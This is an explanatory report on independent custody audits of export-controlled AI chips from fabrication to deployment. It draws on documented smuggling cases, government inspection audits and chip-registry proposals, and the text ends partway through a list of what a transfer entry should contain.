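# Independent custody auditing of restricted AI chips from fabrication to deployment

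## What is an independent custody audit, and what path does a restricted AI chip take?

In an independent custody audit of AI chips, a firm that neither sells nor buys the chips checks whether the record of who has held each one is complete and matches the hardware. US export controls require a government licence before anyone ships advanced AI chips to certain countries or companies. The exporter knows who placed the order. But according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who possessed a chip once it had gone abroad.

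Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire an auditor accredited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers these controls. The auditor would visit data centres at random, count the servers, inspect a few more closely, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. BIS could write this requirement into individual licences. It could also create an exception that lets a shipment go without the licence it would normally need, provided an approved auditor monitors it. The appeal is that private firms would supply inspectors that BIS lacks. Grunewald cites an estimate that smugglers probably moved more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 alone.

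Grunewald's scheme starts with the importer. A fuller scheme would start at the fabrication plant, so that the auditor would know how many chips to account for before any reached a buyer. Nobody has built such a scheme for chips.

### Export control and diversion

An export control makes a shipment abroad depend on government permission. BIS handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It brought advanced AI chips under licence requirements in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Chips are classified by measured performance, such as processing power and the speed at which they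 exchange data with memory and other chips. Recipients on the Entity List, a BIS roster of foreign companies and people, face extra licence requirements.

These controls still apply to a chip after its first sale, so a reexport from one foreign country to another can need a US licence too. They also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Under what BIS calls foreign direct product controls, a chip made abroad can fall under US rules because its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that is itself a product of them. A processor made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia can therefore remain under US export law throughout.

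Diversion is the movement of a restricted item to a place, user or use that its authorisation does not allow. CNAS found that it typically begins with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, followed by a complicated series of resales. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

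A chip can also be diverted without crossing a border. Licence requirements apply to any company whose parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates, so an unlicensed sale within Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese firm's subsidiary may be a violation. Equipment can also be diverted by a change in use. Grunewald gives the example of chipmaking machines that Chinese plants legally imported to make older kinds of chip and then reportedly used to make advanced ones.

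### From wafer to rack

NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a chain of suppliers that handles every phase of production, mostly in Asia. An NVIDIA processor might travel as follows.

The path usually begins in Taiwan, at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the vast majority of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips is there. TSMC prints circuits on a wafer, a round slice of silicon with room for several dozen copies of a large AI processor, each called a die. An auditor would count wafers until they are cut into dies.

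Testers then probe the dies, some of which fail. From this point on, the inventory is counted in dies. Rejects matter to an auditor as much as good dies, because a working die written off as scrap is no longer in the inventory records.

A bare die can't be used until it is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that they can feed the processor data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that TSMC's packaging process places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that connects them. The finished package is what most people mean by "a chip". Some designs put several dies in one package, so there can be fewer packages than good dies. Suppose a wafer carries 60 dies, 48 pass the test,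 and each package takes two. The auditor should then be able to find 24 packages and 12 rejected dies. If there are only 22 packages, four good dies are unaccounted for.

The package then goes to contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Workers mount it on a circuit board to make a module, and modules go into servers. *Business*, the opening chapter of NVIDIA's annual filing, lists modules, subsystems and whole racks among the forms its data-centre products take when customers receive them. One rack design joins 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to 36 conventional processors, so a single line on a shipping document may represent one restricted chip or 72. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the hardware may be sold two or three more times before it reaches the company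 that will run it.

| Stage | Usual holder | Usual place | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry, mostly TSMC | Taiwan | Wafer |
| Testing and cutting | Foundry or test contractor | Taiwan | Die |
| Packaging with memory | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan | Package |
| Mounting on a board | Contract manufacturer | Mainly Asia | Module |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturer or server maker | Mainly Asia, increasingly the Americas | Server or rack |
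| Distribution | Distributor or integrator | Varies with the buyer | Server or rack |
| Operation | Data-centre operator | Any permitted country | Server or rack |
| Repair or resale | Repair firm, broker, new owner | Any country | Module or server |
| Destruction | Recycler | Any country | Module, or scrap by weight |

The stages in the last rows are easy to overlook. When a module fails, a technician sends it away and fits another, so the server's contents change but its serial number stays the same. A second owner may never have dealt with NVIDIA. And unless somebody witnesses the destruction of old hardware, chips recorded as scrapped may actually be missing.

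The holder often does not own what it holds. For example, NVIDIA itself buys some of the memory that a supplier then builds into the product, and a cloud company may own servers in someone else's building. A useful record has to name both the holder and the owner. Governments sometimes add a stop to the route. In February 2026, the United States granted a licence for small numbers of NVIDIA's H200 chips to go to particular Chinese customers, but it required the chips to be inspected in the United States first.

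### What a chain of custody records

A chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held an item, where and when, with evidence for each transfer. Criminal courts have long relied on such records. Police log everyone who handles a seized bag of powder because such bags look alike, and a gap in the log lets the defence argue that somebody swapped the bag. AI chips of the same model also look alike, so a gap in their record could hide a swap.

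*Chain of custody* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is an international standard for commercial chains of custody. It treats custody as more than traceability, the ability to look up an item's history. An organisation is also responsible for the goods at each step, and that responsibility passes along with ownership or control.

The standard describes five models, which differ in how tightly they tie the paperwork to the goods:

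- **Identity preserved:** goods from a single source stay physically apart from all others and remain identifiable as coming from that source.
- **Segregated:** goods from several approved sources may mix with one another, but never with unapproved goods.
- **Controlled blending:** approved and unapproved goods mix in a known proportion.
- **Mass balance:** approved and unapproved goods mix, and only the totals have to agree over a set period.
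- **Book and claim:** certificates trade separately from the goods, as with green electricity. ISO gave this model a standard of its own in January 2026.

Most of these don't work for chips. Suppose a warehouse receives 1,000 licensed processors. Under mass balance, it could send approved buyers 900 of them plus 100 older units and secretly sell the other 100, and the totals would still match. Book and claim would let a data centre hold 1,000 certificates without having any processors. Segregation would keep the older units out, but it would let the warehouse mix identical chips from different suppliers. If one later turned up in Shenzhen, nobody could trace its path back through the warehouse.

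The identity preserved model is the only one in ISO's comparison that lets anyone identify a given item's source. ISO defines a source as an originator at a location, typically a supplier or manufacturer, so every processor from one TSMC plant has the same source. A chip scheme needs to track individual chips, so it also requires serialisation, which means marking each chip with its own identifier.

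ISO also allows a company to use its supplier's custody model or a looser one, but not a stricter one. So if one distributor pools its chips, no company downstream can restore the item-by-item record.

There is a deeper mismatch. ISO wrote its models for people who care about what comes in, such as the buyer of certified timber who wants to be sure that it really is certified. If some certified timber leaks out and a merchant sells it as ordinary wood, no buyer has been cheated. ISO's volume check accordingly asks whether sales of certified goods match *or do not exceed* purchases. An auditor of restricted chips has the opposite worry, because the leak is the offence. The check that matters is reconciliation, which has to balance exactly at every holder:

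opening stock + units received = units shipped + units scrapped + closing stock

If the right-hand side comes out smaller, chips are missing.

### Who audits, and what the audit must establish

Auditors usually classify audits by who does the checking, as the American National Standards Institute's guide *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained* describes. In a first-party audit, a company checks itself, as when a server maker counts the modules in its own warehouse against its purchase records. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner does the checking. For example, a cloud company might send engineers to the factory that assembles its servers to check that the serial numbers match its order. In a third-party audit, the checker is an organisation with no stake on either side, such as an inspection firm that counts the servers in a data centre on a regulator's behalf. Under ISO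 wording reproduced by ERA, the European Union's railway agency, government agencies are also third parties. In that sense, an end-use check, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer, is already a third-party audit.

According to ANSI, an audit by external consultants is still a first-party audit, rather than a third-party one, if they act for the company under examination. In Grunewald's scheme, the importer would choose and pay the auditor. Unlike a consultant, though, the auditor would also answer to BIS, which would accredit it, approve its audit plan, receive its reports of suspected violations, and penalise it if it failed to carry out the plan. Grunewald would let accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, specialist start-ups, and manufacturers apply. But a chipmaker that inspected its own chips at its customers' sites would not meet ISO's definition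 of a third party, which requires independence from whoever provides the goods.

Whoever performs it, a custody audit has to establish three things: that the record has an entry for every handover of every unit, that the hardware in the rack is the hardware in the record rather than an older board with a copied label, and that the holder is who it claims to be. The Malaysian case shows why no one of these is enough alone. Inspectors who visited at the right time would have found genuine chips at the location listed in the paperwork, but the buyer was a shell company, and the chips were there only as long as the smuggler needed them to be. The buyer's identity has to be checked before the sale, and the chips' presence repeatedly afterward.

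*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) divides verification into location, user and use. A custody audit covers location and user, but not use. A chip can be in the right rack, with the right owner, and still run a prohibited job.

Avellar names three parties that could carry out such checks: BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. Only the first two are available as of late 2026, because no accreditation system for chip auditors exists. A data-centre owner can pay an inspection firm to count its servers, but BIS has not examined that firm's methods and has no accreditation to revoke if the count is wrong.

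## Why do checks by sellers and governments miss diverted chips?

No accredited auditors are currently at work, so the companies that sell the chips and government officers do the checking. Both already read documents, visit buyers and count servers, but restricted chips still reach China in large numbers.

### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval). The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100. Newer chips count for more, with a B200 worth about 2.5 by Epoch AI's figures. An auditor counts chips rather than computing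 power, so the median of about 466,000 chips is more useful here.

To estimate how many chips had been diverted, Epoch AI first listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had allegedly left legitimate channels or gone missing. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, and raised it to account for undetected diversion. The upward adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, and the two ends of that range imply totals that differ by a factor of eight. It based this range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chips.

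In the second approach, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first approach. The closeness of the two medians is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

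Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the list of alleged diversions. One is the Super Micro case, described below. The other rests on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported more chips than were in its data centres. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), for 2024 alone, ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand diverted chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS also extrapolated from known cases, and warned that the result is not a count of confirmed ones. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 169,000 chips, but this only weakly confirms the CNAS estimate because Epoch AI took much of its grey-market model from CNAS.

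Trade and procurement records give firmer but far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together, these shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or roughly 0.5% of the sales at issue in the Super Micro case.

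The totals are small because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and searched just six months of Chinese government records. Such a search misses restricted servers that a smuggler declares as ordinary computer parts. Trade records can therefore show that a smuggling route exists, but not how many chips move along it.

Comparing two countries' trade records can catch some false declarations, since a smuggler may declare the goods honestly at one end. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But trade records can also differ without any smuggling, for reasons such as different ways of valuing goods or assigning them to a country.

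### The Super Micro charges

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers that use NVIDIA's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send the company's servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The following account is the prosecutors', and most of it has not been tested in court.

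The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a front company in Southeast Asia that ordered servers at the defendants' direction, as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers went on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure.

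Super Micro's compliance staff raised concerns, but senior people at the company allegedly undermined their checks. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says the staff put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped control access during audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

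Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. According to the Department of Justice, the auditors saw non-working replicas of the servers, set out in a rented warehouse after the real ones had left for China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of these replicas during the scheme. An audit that only counts boxes and reads labels cannot detect such replicas.

Some of the same replicas, with new labels, were then allegedly staged for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection and don't claim that the officers were fooled, so it isn't evidence that the officers failed.

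The August audit also came late, about three months after the half-billion dollars' worth of servers had allegedly gone. An auditor who recognised the replicas on sight could have stopped later sales to Company-1, but could not have brought those servers back.

Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that in an earlier inquiry, in 2024, a member of Super Micro's board reviewed 11 export transactions and also found no evidence of diversion. The alleged scheme was already running by then. The sample was small, and an inquiry led by a director is a first-party audit, even if she carried it out honestly.

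On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私*, the court will sentence him in September 2027, and Chang has not yet appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027. Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

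Super Micro itself is not a defendant. In August 2026 it announced that a second board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. But the authorities are still examining its controls. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, reports that a grand jury has subpoenaed documents about its compliance programme, and that BIS and the Securities and Exchange Commission have also made inquiries.

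### The order for 130 servers in Taiwan

A Taiwanese case tested NVIDIA's checks as well as Super Micro's. Prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* (2026) reports that eight of them, including one employee of NVIDIA's Taiwan unit and two of Super Micro's, face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports, and that the ninth is accused in a related case about a distributor's money. No verdict had been reported by November 2026, so these too are allegations.

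UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人* describes how the sellers vet a buyer, according to the indictment. The buyer must first get onto NVIDIA's list of approved customers. It then signs statements about who will use the servers and for what, and promises not to resell them. The Taiwanese and American offices of both companies review the file. If the order is for eight servers or more, sales and technical staff from both companies also inspect the site.

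This process is demanding on paper, and the order went through all of it. Flying Tiger, a server trading company on the whitelist, asked for 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips. It declared that it would run them itself, in rented space at a Taiwanese data centre.

Prosecutors say insiders helped Flying Tiger past each check. A Super Micro manager allegedly explained the review process so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right papers. A distributor provided the money, which kept Super Micro from examining the source of Flying Tiger's own funds. On 10 September 2025, staff from both sellers visited the data centre, where Flying Tiger allegedly passed off a price quotation as a lease. The space it had rented was too small for 130 servers.

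Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the trade publication Digitimes, reported that the inspectors found the site incapable of running the order and that nobody spoke up. More detailed accounts of the indictment contradict this. UDN reports that the accused concealed the shortfall from NVIDIA and Super Micro employees who knew nothing of the scheme. TNW (2026), a technology news site, likewise reports that an NVIDIA manager and a Super Micro employee, both now charged, took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the site, and that the NVIDIA manager then reported the inspection as complete.

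The difference affects how to design an audit. If the inspectors saw the problem and kept quiet, more honest inspectors would have reported it. But if the accused hid the problem, even honest inspectors needed a better test, such as asking the data centre directly how much space and power Flying Tiger had under contract.

Super Micro approved the sale and delivered the servers in three batches, in January and March 2026. Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong.

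Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 servers. They noticed irregularities in a shipment bound for Japan and demanded an export permit for strategic goods. The exporter allegedly supported its application with forged material, but the scheme came to light before it got the permit. This routine border check worked only after 74 servers had left Taiwan, 16 of them openly bound for China.

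Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆*, a Singaporean newspaper report, puts the profit on the 74 servers at about $21.2 million, or nearly $290,000 each. It adds that the two Super Micro employees earned bonuses worth tens of thousands of dollars for completing the order. Those bonuses came from Super Micro's ordinary sales incentives, so the people best placed to stop the sale were paid more if it went through.

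Prosecutors call the NVIDIA manager the key figure in releasing the chips. They allege he hid that Flying Tiger lacked funds and that the money came from a company in mainland China. But NVIDIA said in a statement carried by World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器* that it had investigated thoroughly and found no sign that its employee knew of the alleged diversion by other companies' staff.

### What NVIDIA can see for itself

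NVIDIA generally argues that diverting chips isn't worthwhile. After the US charges in March, a spokesperson said that NVIDIA provides no service or support for diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

Losing support hurts a buyer because servers break, but prices in China suggest that many buyers accept the loss. TNW has reported that B300 servers sell there for around $1 million each, close to double the American price. Refusing support also doesn't reveal where a diverted server is, and it affects the owner only if they ask for help.

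NVIDIA staff also inspect some customers' sites. Epoch AI cites press reports about a broker known as William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory NVIDIA inspection. Epoch AI nonetheless lists the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

According to reports on Megaspeed, the company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA's staff catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 when they visited its sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage, in transit or at a site nobody visited, and the gap alone doesn't show that any went to China. A custody auditor would have to keep investigating until the record accounted for every GPU. NVIDIA's inspectors had no such duty, and Megaspeed was a multi-billion-dollar customer.

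### Government inspections

Government officers, unlike sellers, don't profit from chip sales. Their main weakness is that there are very few of them. BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls, from machine tools to chips. It has had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes both Company-1 and Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres.

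The best evidence on how these checks work comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which was not about chips. It examined 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. The other 94, about one in seven, were "unverified", meaning that the officer could not complete the check. For instance, the buyer might have refused to cooperate, or the officer might have been unable to find the company.

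Choosing what to inspect was a large part of the problem. BIS staff searched millions of shipping records by hand, using filters and spreadsheets. Their methods also varied, with one specialist looking at transactions 12 months old and another going back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed didn't know about BIS's written targeting priorities or didn't use them.

The inspector general's staff reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no supporting documents in BIS's central system. BIS specialists later produced documents for 79 of those. They could find no records for seven checks, not even the officer's trip report.

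BIS checks less than 1% of exported items each year, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that this gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. The haphazard targeting is a more serious finding than the low percentage, because most exports don't need a visit and checking 1% could be enough if BIS chose the right items.

These weaknesses probably apply to AI chips too, because the targeting system, the database and the officers are not specific to Russia. Specialists learned of the October 2022 chip controls by email, one of many updates they had to keep track of themselves. But AI chips have far fewer sellers than the ordinary electronics that Russia has been trying to buy, which should make suspicious orders easier to find. The audit also covers a period before the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases. BIS may have improved since, and it accepted four of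 the inspector general's six recommendations. However, an audit in 2020 had already found inconsistent targeting, and the written guides that BIS produced in response only explained how to enter data.

BIS also has to divide its checks between chips and other controlled exports. In fiscal 2023, it made 502 checks related to Russia and Belarus, about a third of its usual annual total.

Advance notice also limits what BIS's visits can catch. Staff notify the foreign government, the company or both, then set a date with the US embassy's help, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. A buyer who prepares well enough will get a favourable rating, so some of the 544 favourable results could be wrong. Nobody knows how many, because the inspector general tested BIS's paperwork and did not send anyone back to the sites.

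### Which failures an outside auditor would fix

An independent auditor would have helped with some of these failures and made no difference to others.

| Check | What allegedly or reportedly went wrong | Kind of failure | Would an independent auditor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's holds on shipments | Executives worked to remove them | Independence | Yes, if the seller can't overrule it |
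| Super Micro's choice of auditor | A manager arranged a "friendly" one | Independence | Yes, if the manager has no say in the choice |
| Super Micro's stock audit | Replicas stood in for servers | Technique | Not by itself |
| Joint site visit in Taiwan | Insiders hid a shortage of space | Independence and technique | Partly |
| Commerce Department inspection | Replicas staged again | Technique | No, the officers were already independent |
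| BIS end-use checks in general | Few officers, manual targeting, missing records | Capacity | Yes for visits, less so for follow-up |

The clearest advantage of outside inspectors is their independence from the seller. They earn no commission on a sale of 130 servers, and a sales executive at the manufacturer can't order their firm to drop its objections. The advantage is smaller if the buyer picks and pays the auditor, as in Grunewald's proposal, because Company-1 would then have had a strong incentive to look for a lenient one.

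Private auditors would also allow more visits, but they would report to BIS, which has had trouble acting on the bad results it already gets. Of the 38 unfavourable checks in the inspector general's audit, seven never led to an investigative lead. After the 94 unverified checks, BIS never added 15 of the companies to the watch list it uses to screen licence applicants more closely, and it took 706 days to add another. BIS attributed the delays to its workload. A thousand new auditors would add to that workload, and unless BIS hired people to read their reports, it might not act on much of what they found.

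Even a careful, independent inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers will pass a warehouse full of good replicas. The inspector also needs a way to test that a server is real, ideally while it is running.

An independent inspector can still visit at the wrong time. The joint visit in Taiwan took place about four months before Super Micro delivered the first servers. The visitors could judge whether the site was suitable, but they had no servers to count. Flying Tiger exported its first 16 servers to China on 20 January 2026, the same month that deliveries began. Even honest quarterly inspections could have missed these servers. To catch such a sale in time, an auditor would need to learn of each transfer as it happened.

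## How would custody be recorded at each step from the fabrication plant to the data centre?

An auditor can learn of a transfer as it happens only if the companies involved must report it to someone who keeps the reports. Most proposals for this centre on a chip registry, a database that links each chip's identifier to its current owner and location. Researchers have outlined several registries since 2023, which differ on where the record should begin and how small a diversion it should detect.

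### What researchers have proposed

Most of the designs were meant to verify rules on training AI systems, not to enforce export controls. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors pick chips at random and check what their owners had used them for. The inspectors would need a complete list to pick from, so the paper also proposes a chip-owner directory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) outlines an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) places a registry inside a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries that regulate advanced AI could import the best chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah,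 Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) pairs a registry of factory output with a custody database for finished chips, as part of a plan to let governments halt large training runs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts more weight on data centres, whose operators would declare their chips and let inspectors count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, ranging from security features on chips to whistleblower programmes. Custody checks are one component, meant to rule out large hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues think a registry would make this easier but isn't strictly necessary.

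CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which Grunewald wrote with Tim Fist, proposes adding a notification rule to the existing export regulations. This is the proposal closest to current US practice. Grunewald and Fist say BIS could do this without a bigger budget or new legal powers.

| Proposal | Who keeps the record | When a chip enters it | Who answers for a missing chip | What auditors check |
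|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Possibly a consortium of governments | On reaching its final owner, after verified transport from the fab | The most recent holder | Production lines and random samples of chips |
| Sastry and colleagues | Left open | During production | Whoever an audit finds liable | The ledger of transfers |
| Belfield | The US and its allies | At fabrication | The latest holder | Random entries, and sites from fabs to data centres |
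| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A new international body | At manufacture | No single rule; customs can seize unregistered chips | Factory logs, customs and purchase data, data centres |
| Scher and Thiergart | A central regulator | When its owner declares it, or from the factory if new | Left open | Random samples in declared data centres |
| Baker and colleagues | Left open; owners declare large clusters | Checks begin at manufacture | Left open; failing to report a violation may suggest complicity | Location and owner of random samples, until destruction |
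| CNAS | BIS | At the first large transfer involving a foreign place or company | Whoever failed to report a transfer | Chip locations, if BIS asks |

A treaty inspector can tolerate small leaks. Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a data centre that can train a leading model needs so many chips. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, and would consider exempting small users. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training runs spread over many sites. Such runs are less efficient and need more hardware in total, so it would be hard to use them to evade a registry covering most chips.

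An export-control auditor has less room for error. At eight chips per server, the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case would hold 1,040 chips. That is far fewer than a leading AI cluster contains, but any of them that reached China allegedly did so illegally.

Counting chips from the factory gives the auditor a total to check later figures against, and there are few factories to watch. Shavit estimated that fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* adds that a US rule on registering chips at manufacture would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors, because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of the market. Tracking the chips afterwards is harder. The paper says that requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies would mean drastically expanding the US rules that cover foreign-made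 goods.

Starting at the data centre could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of owners and locations could be running in under a year, though they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and have low confidence in most of their estimates. But an owner could leave hidden chips out of its declaration, and without a count from the factory nobody would notice. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to track new chips from manufacture as well.

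Belfield suggests a minimal registry could run on reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover the main factory and several of the largest buyers, but no specialist server maker or distributor. A chip that NVIDIA sold to Super Micro would drop out of the record before it reached the buyers at the centre of the American and Taiwanese cases.

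CNAS's rule would cover those buyers. Anyone who started a transaction that moved more than 100 controlled items, or changed their owner, would have a month to report it to BIS if a foreign place or company was involved. CNAS expects the cost to be minor, since large sellers already track most of the information and small ones sell few enough chips to report by hand.

The threshold and the deadline both leave gaps. The export category includes whole computers as well as components, so a server might count as one item. If so, none of the three routes by which the Taiwanese servers allegedly reached China (50, 16 and eight servers) would have crossed the threshold. The one-month deadline is also slow, given that Flying Tiger allegedly exported its first servers in the same month that deliveries began.

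A more basic problem is that BIS would receive reports of transfers but not of chips held or scrapped, so it couldn't reconcile the records. Under an earlier proposal by Fist and Grunewald, as described in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, owners would also report which chips they possess and which they take out of service. A custody audit needs those reports because a chip can disappear from a warehouse without anybody recording a transfer.

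### The last recorded holder

Shavit and Belfield both make the most recent holder in the record responsible for missing items. Shavit applies this rule to wafers and dies that have not yet become chips, and Belfield applies it to finished chips. If a distributor signs for 80 servers and can later present only 78, it is responsible for the other two, even if it says that a driver stole them or that the manufacturer never packed them.

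The rule is harsh, but it gives every company a reason to count the chips it receives before signing for them, and to get a signature for the chips it sends on. Without it, the distributor could blame the carrier, the carrier could blame the manufacturer, and a regulator would have to work out who was telling the truth.

Under the rule, a regulator knows whom to question but can't conclude that the holder diverted anything, since warehouses burn down and servers get stolen. Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner reports that a large number of chips have been lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

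Making the last recorded holder liable is also a weak deterrent when that holder has nothing to lose. In the Malaysian case, the last recorded holder would have been the smuggler's shell company, which he could have abandoned. Liability would deter such a buyer only if the buyer had put down a deposit, or if the company that sold to it were also liable.

### Giving each chip an identity

The record should begin before testing shows which dies work. A wafer number and a position on the wafer are enough to identify a die, so a wafer with 60 positions has 60 entries in the record, including any faulty dies. When testers probe the wafer, the manufacturer can write a permanent identifier into each working die and link it to the die's position.

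Waiting until packaging to assign identifiers would be simpler, but a die that the factory had already written off would then have no identifier of its own. If it were later found in a server, nobody could show that it was the die the factory had written off.

The identifier must also be hard to copy. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined adversary. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a cryptographic identifier, embedded in the hardware or linked to the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Sastry and colleagues would add a physical identifier during production, but consider it an open question how to do so cheaply without harming the chip. Testing any of these identifiers on site is a separate problem.

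The die then has to remain traceable inside larger products. The packaging plant links the package's number to the die or dies inside. The module maker links the module to the package, and the server maker links the server to, say, eight modules. Each link needs a start date and, if somebody takes the product apart, an end date.

These links save a lot of work because one ledger entry for a server records the movement of all eight chips. They can also hide theft, because if a worker removes two modules after assembly, the entry will still list eight chips. So the server maker should read the identifiers from the finished machine while it is running, instead of copying them from a packing list, and the receiver should read them again on arrival.

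Chips sold before the registry opened have no recorded history. Scher and Thiergart note that millions already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to identify existing stockpiles, and warns that spreading chips among many small owners will make it much harder to gather them later. The record for each of these chips would have to start with the owner's declaration, which an auditor would check against the hardware. Most smuggled chips would stay unrecorded, because their holders have no reason to declare them.

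### What a transfer entry contains

Al Ramiah and colleagues would log serial numbers, ownership history, declared use, and any transfer between organisations or across borders. An auditor enforcing export controls would need somewhat more. A usable entry would contain:

- the identifier of every chip, and of the server or rack that contains it;
- the company releasing the goods, the company receiving them, and the owner if that is somebody else;
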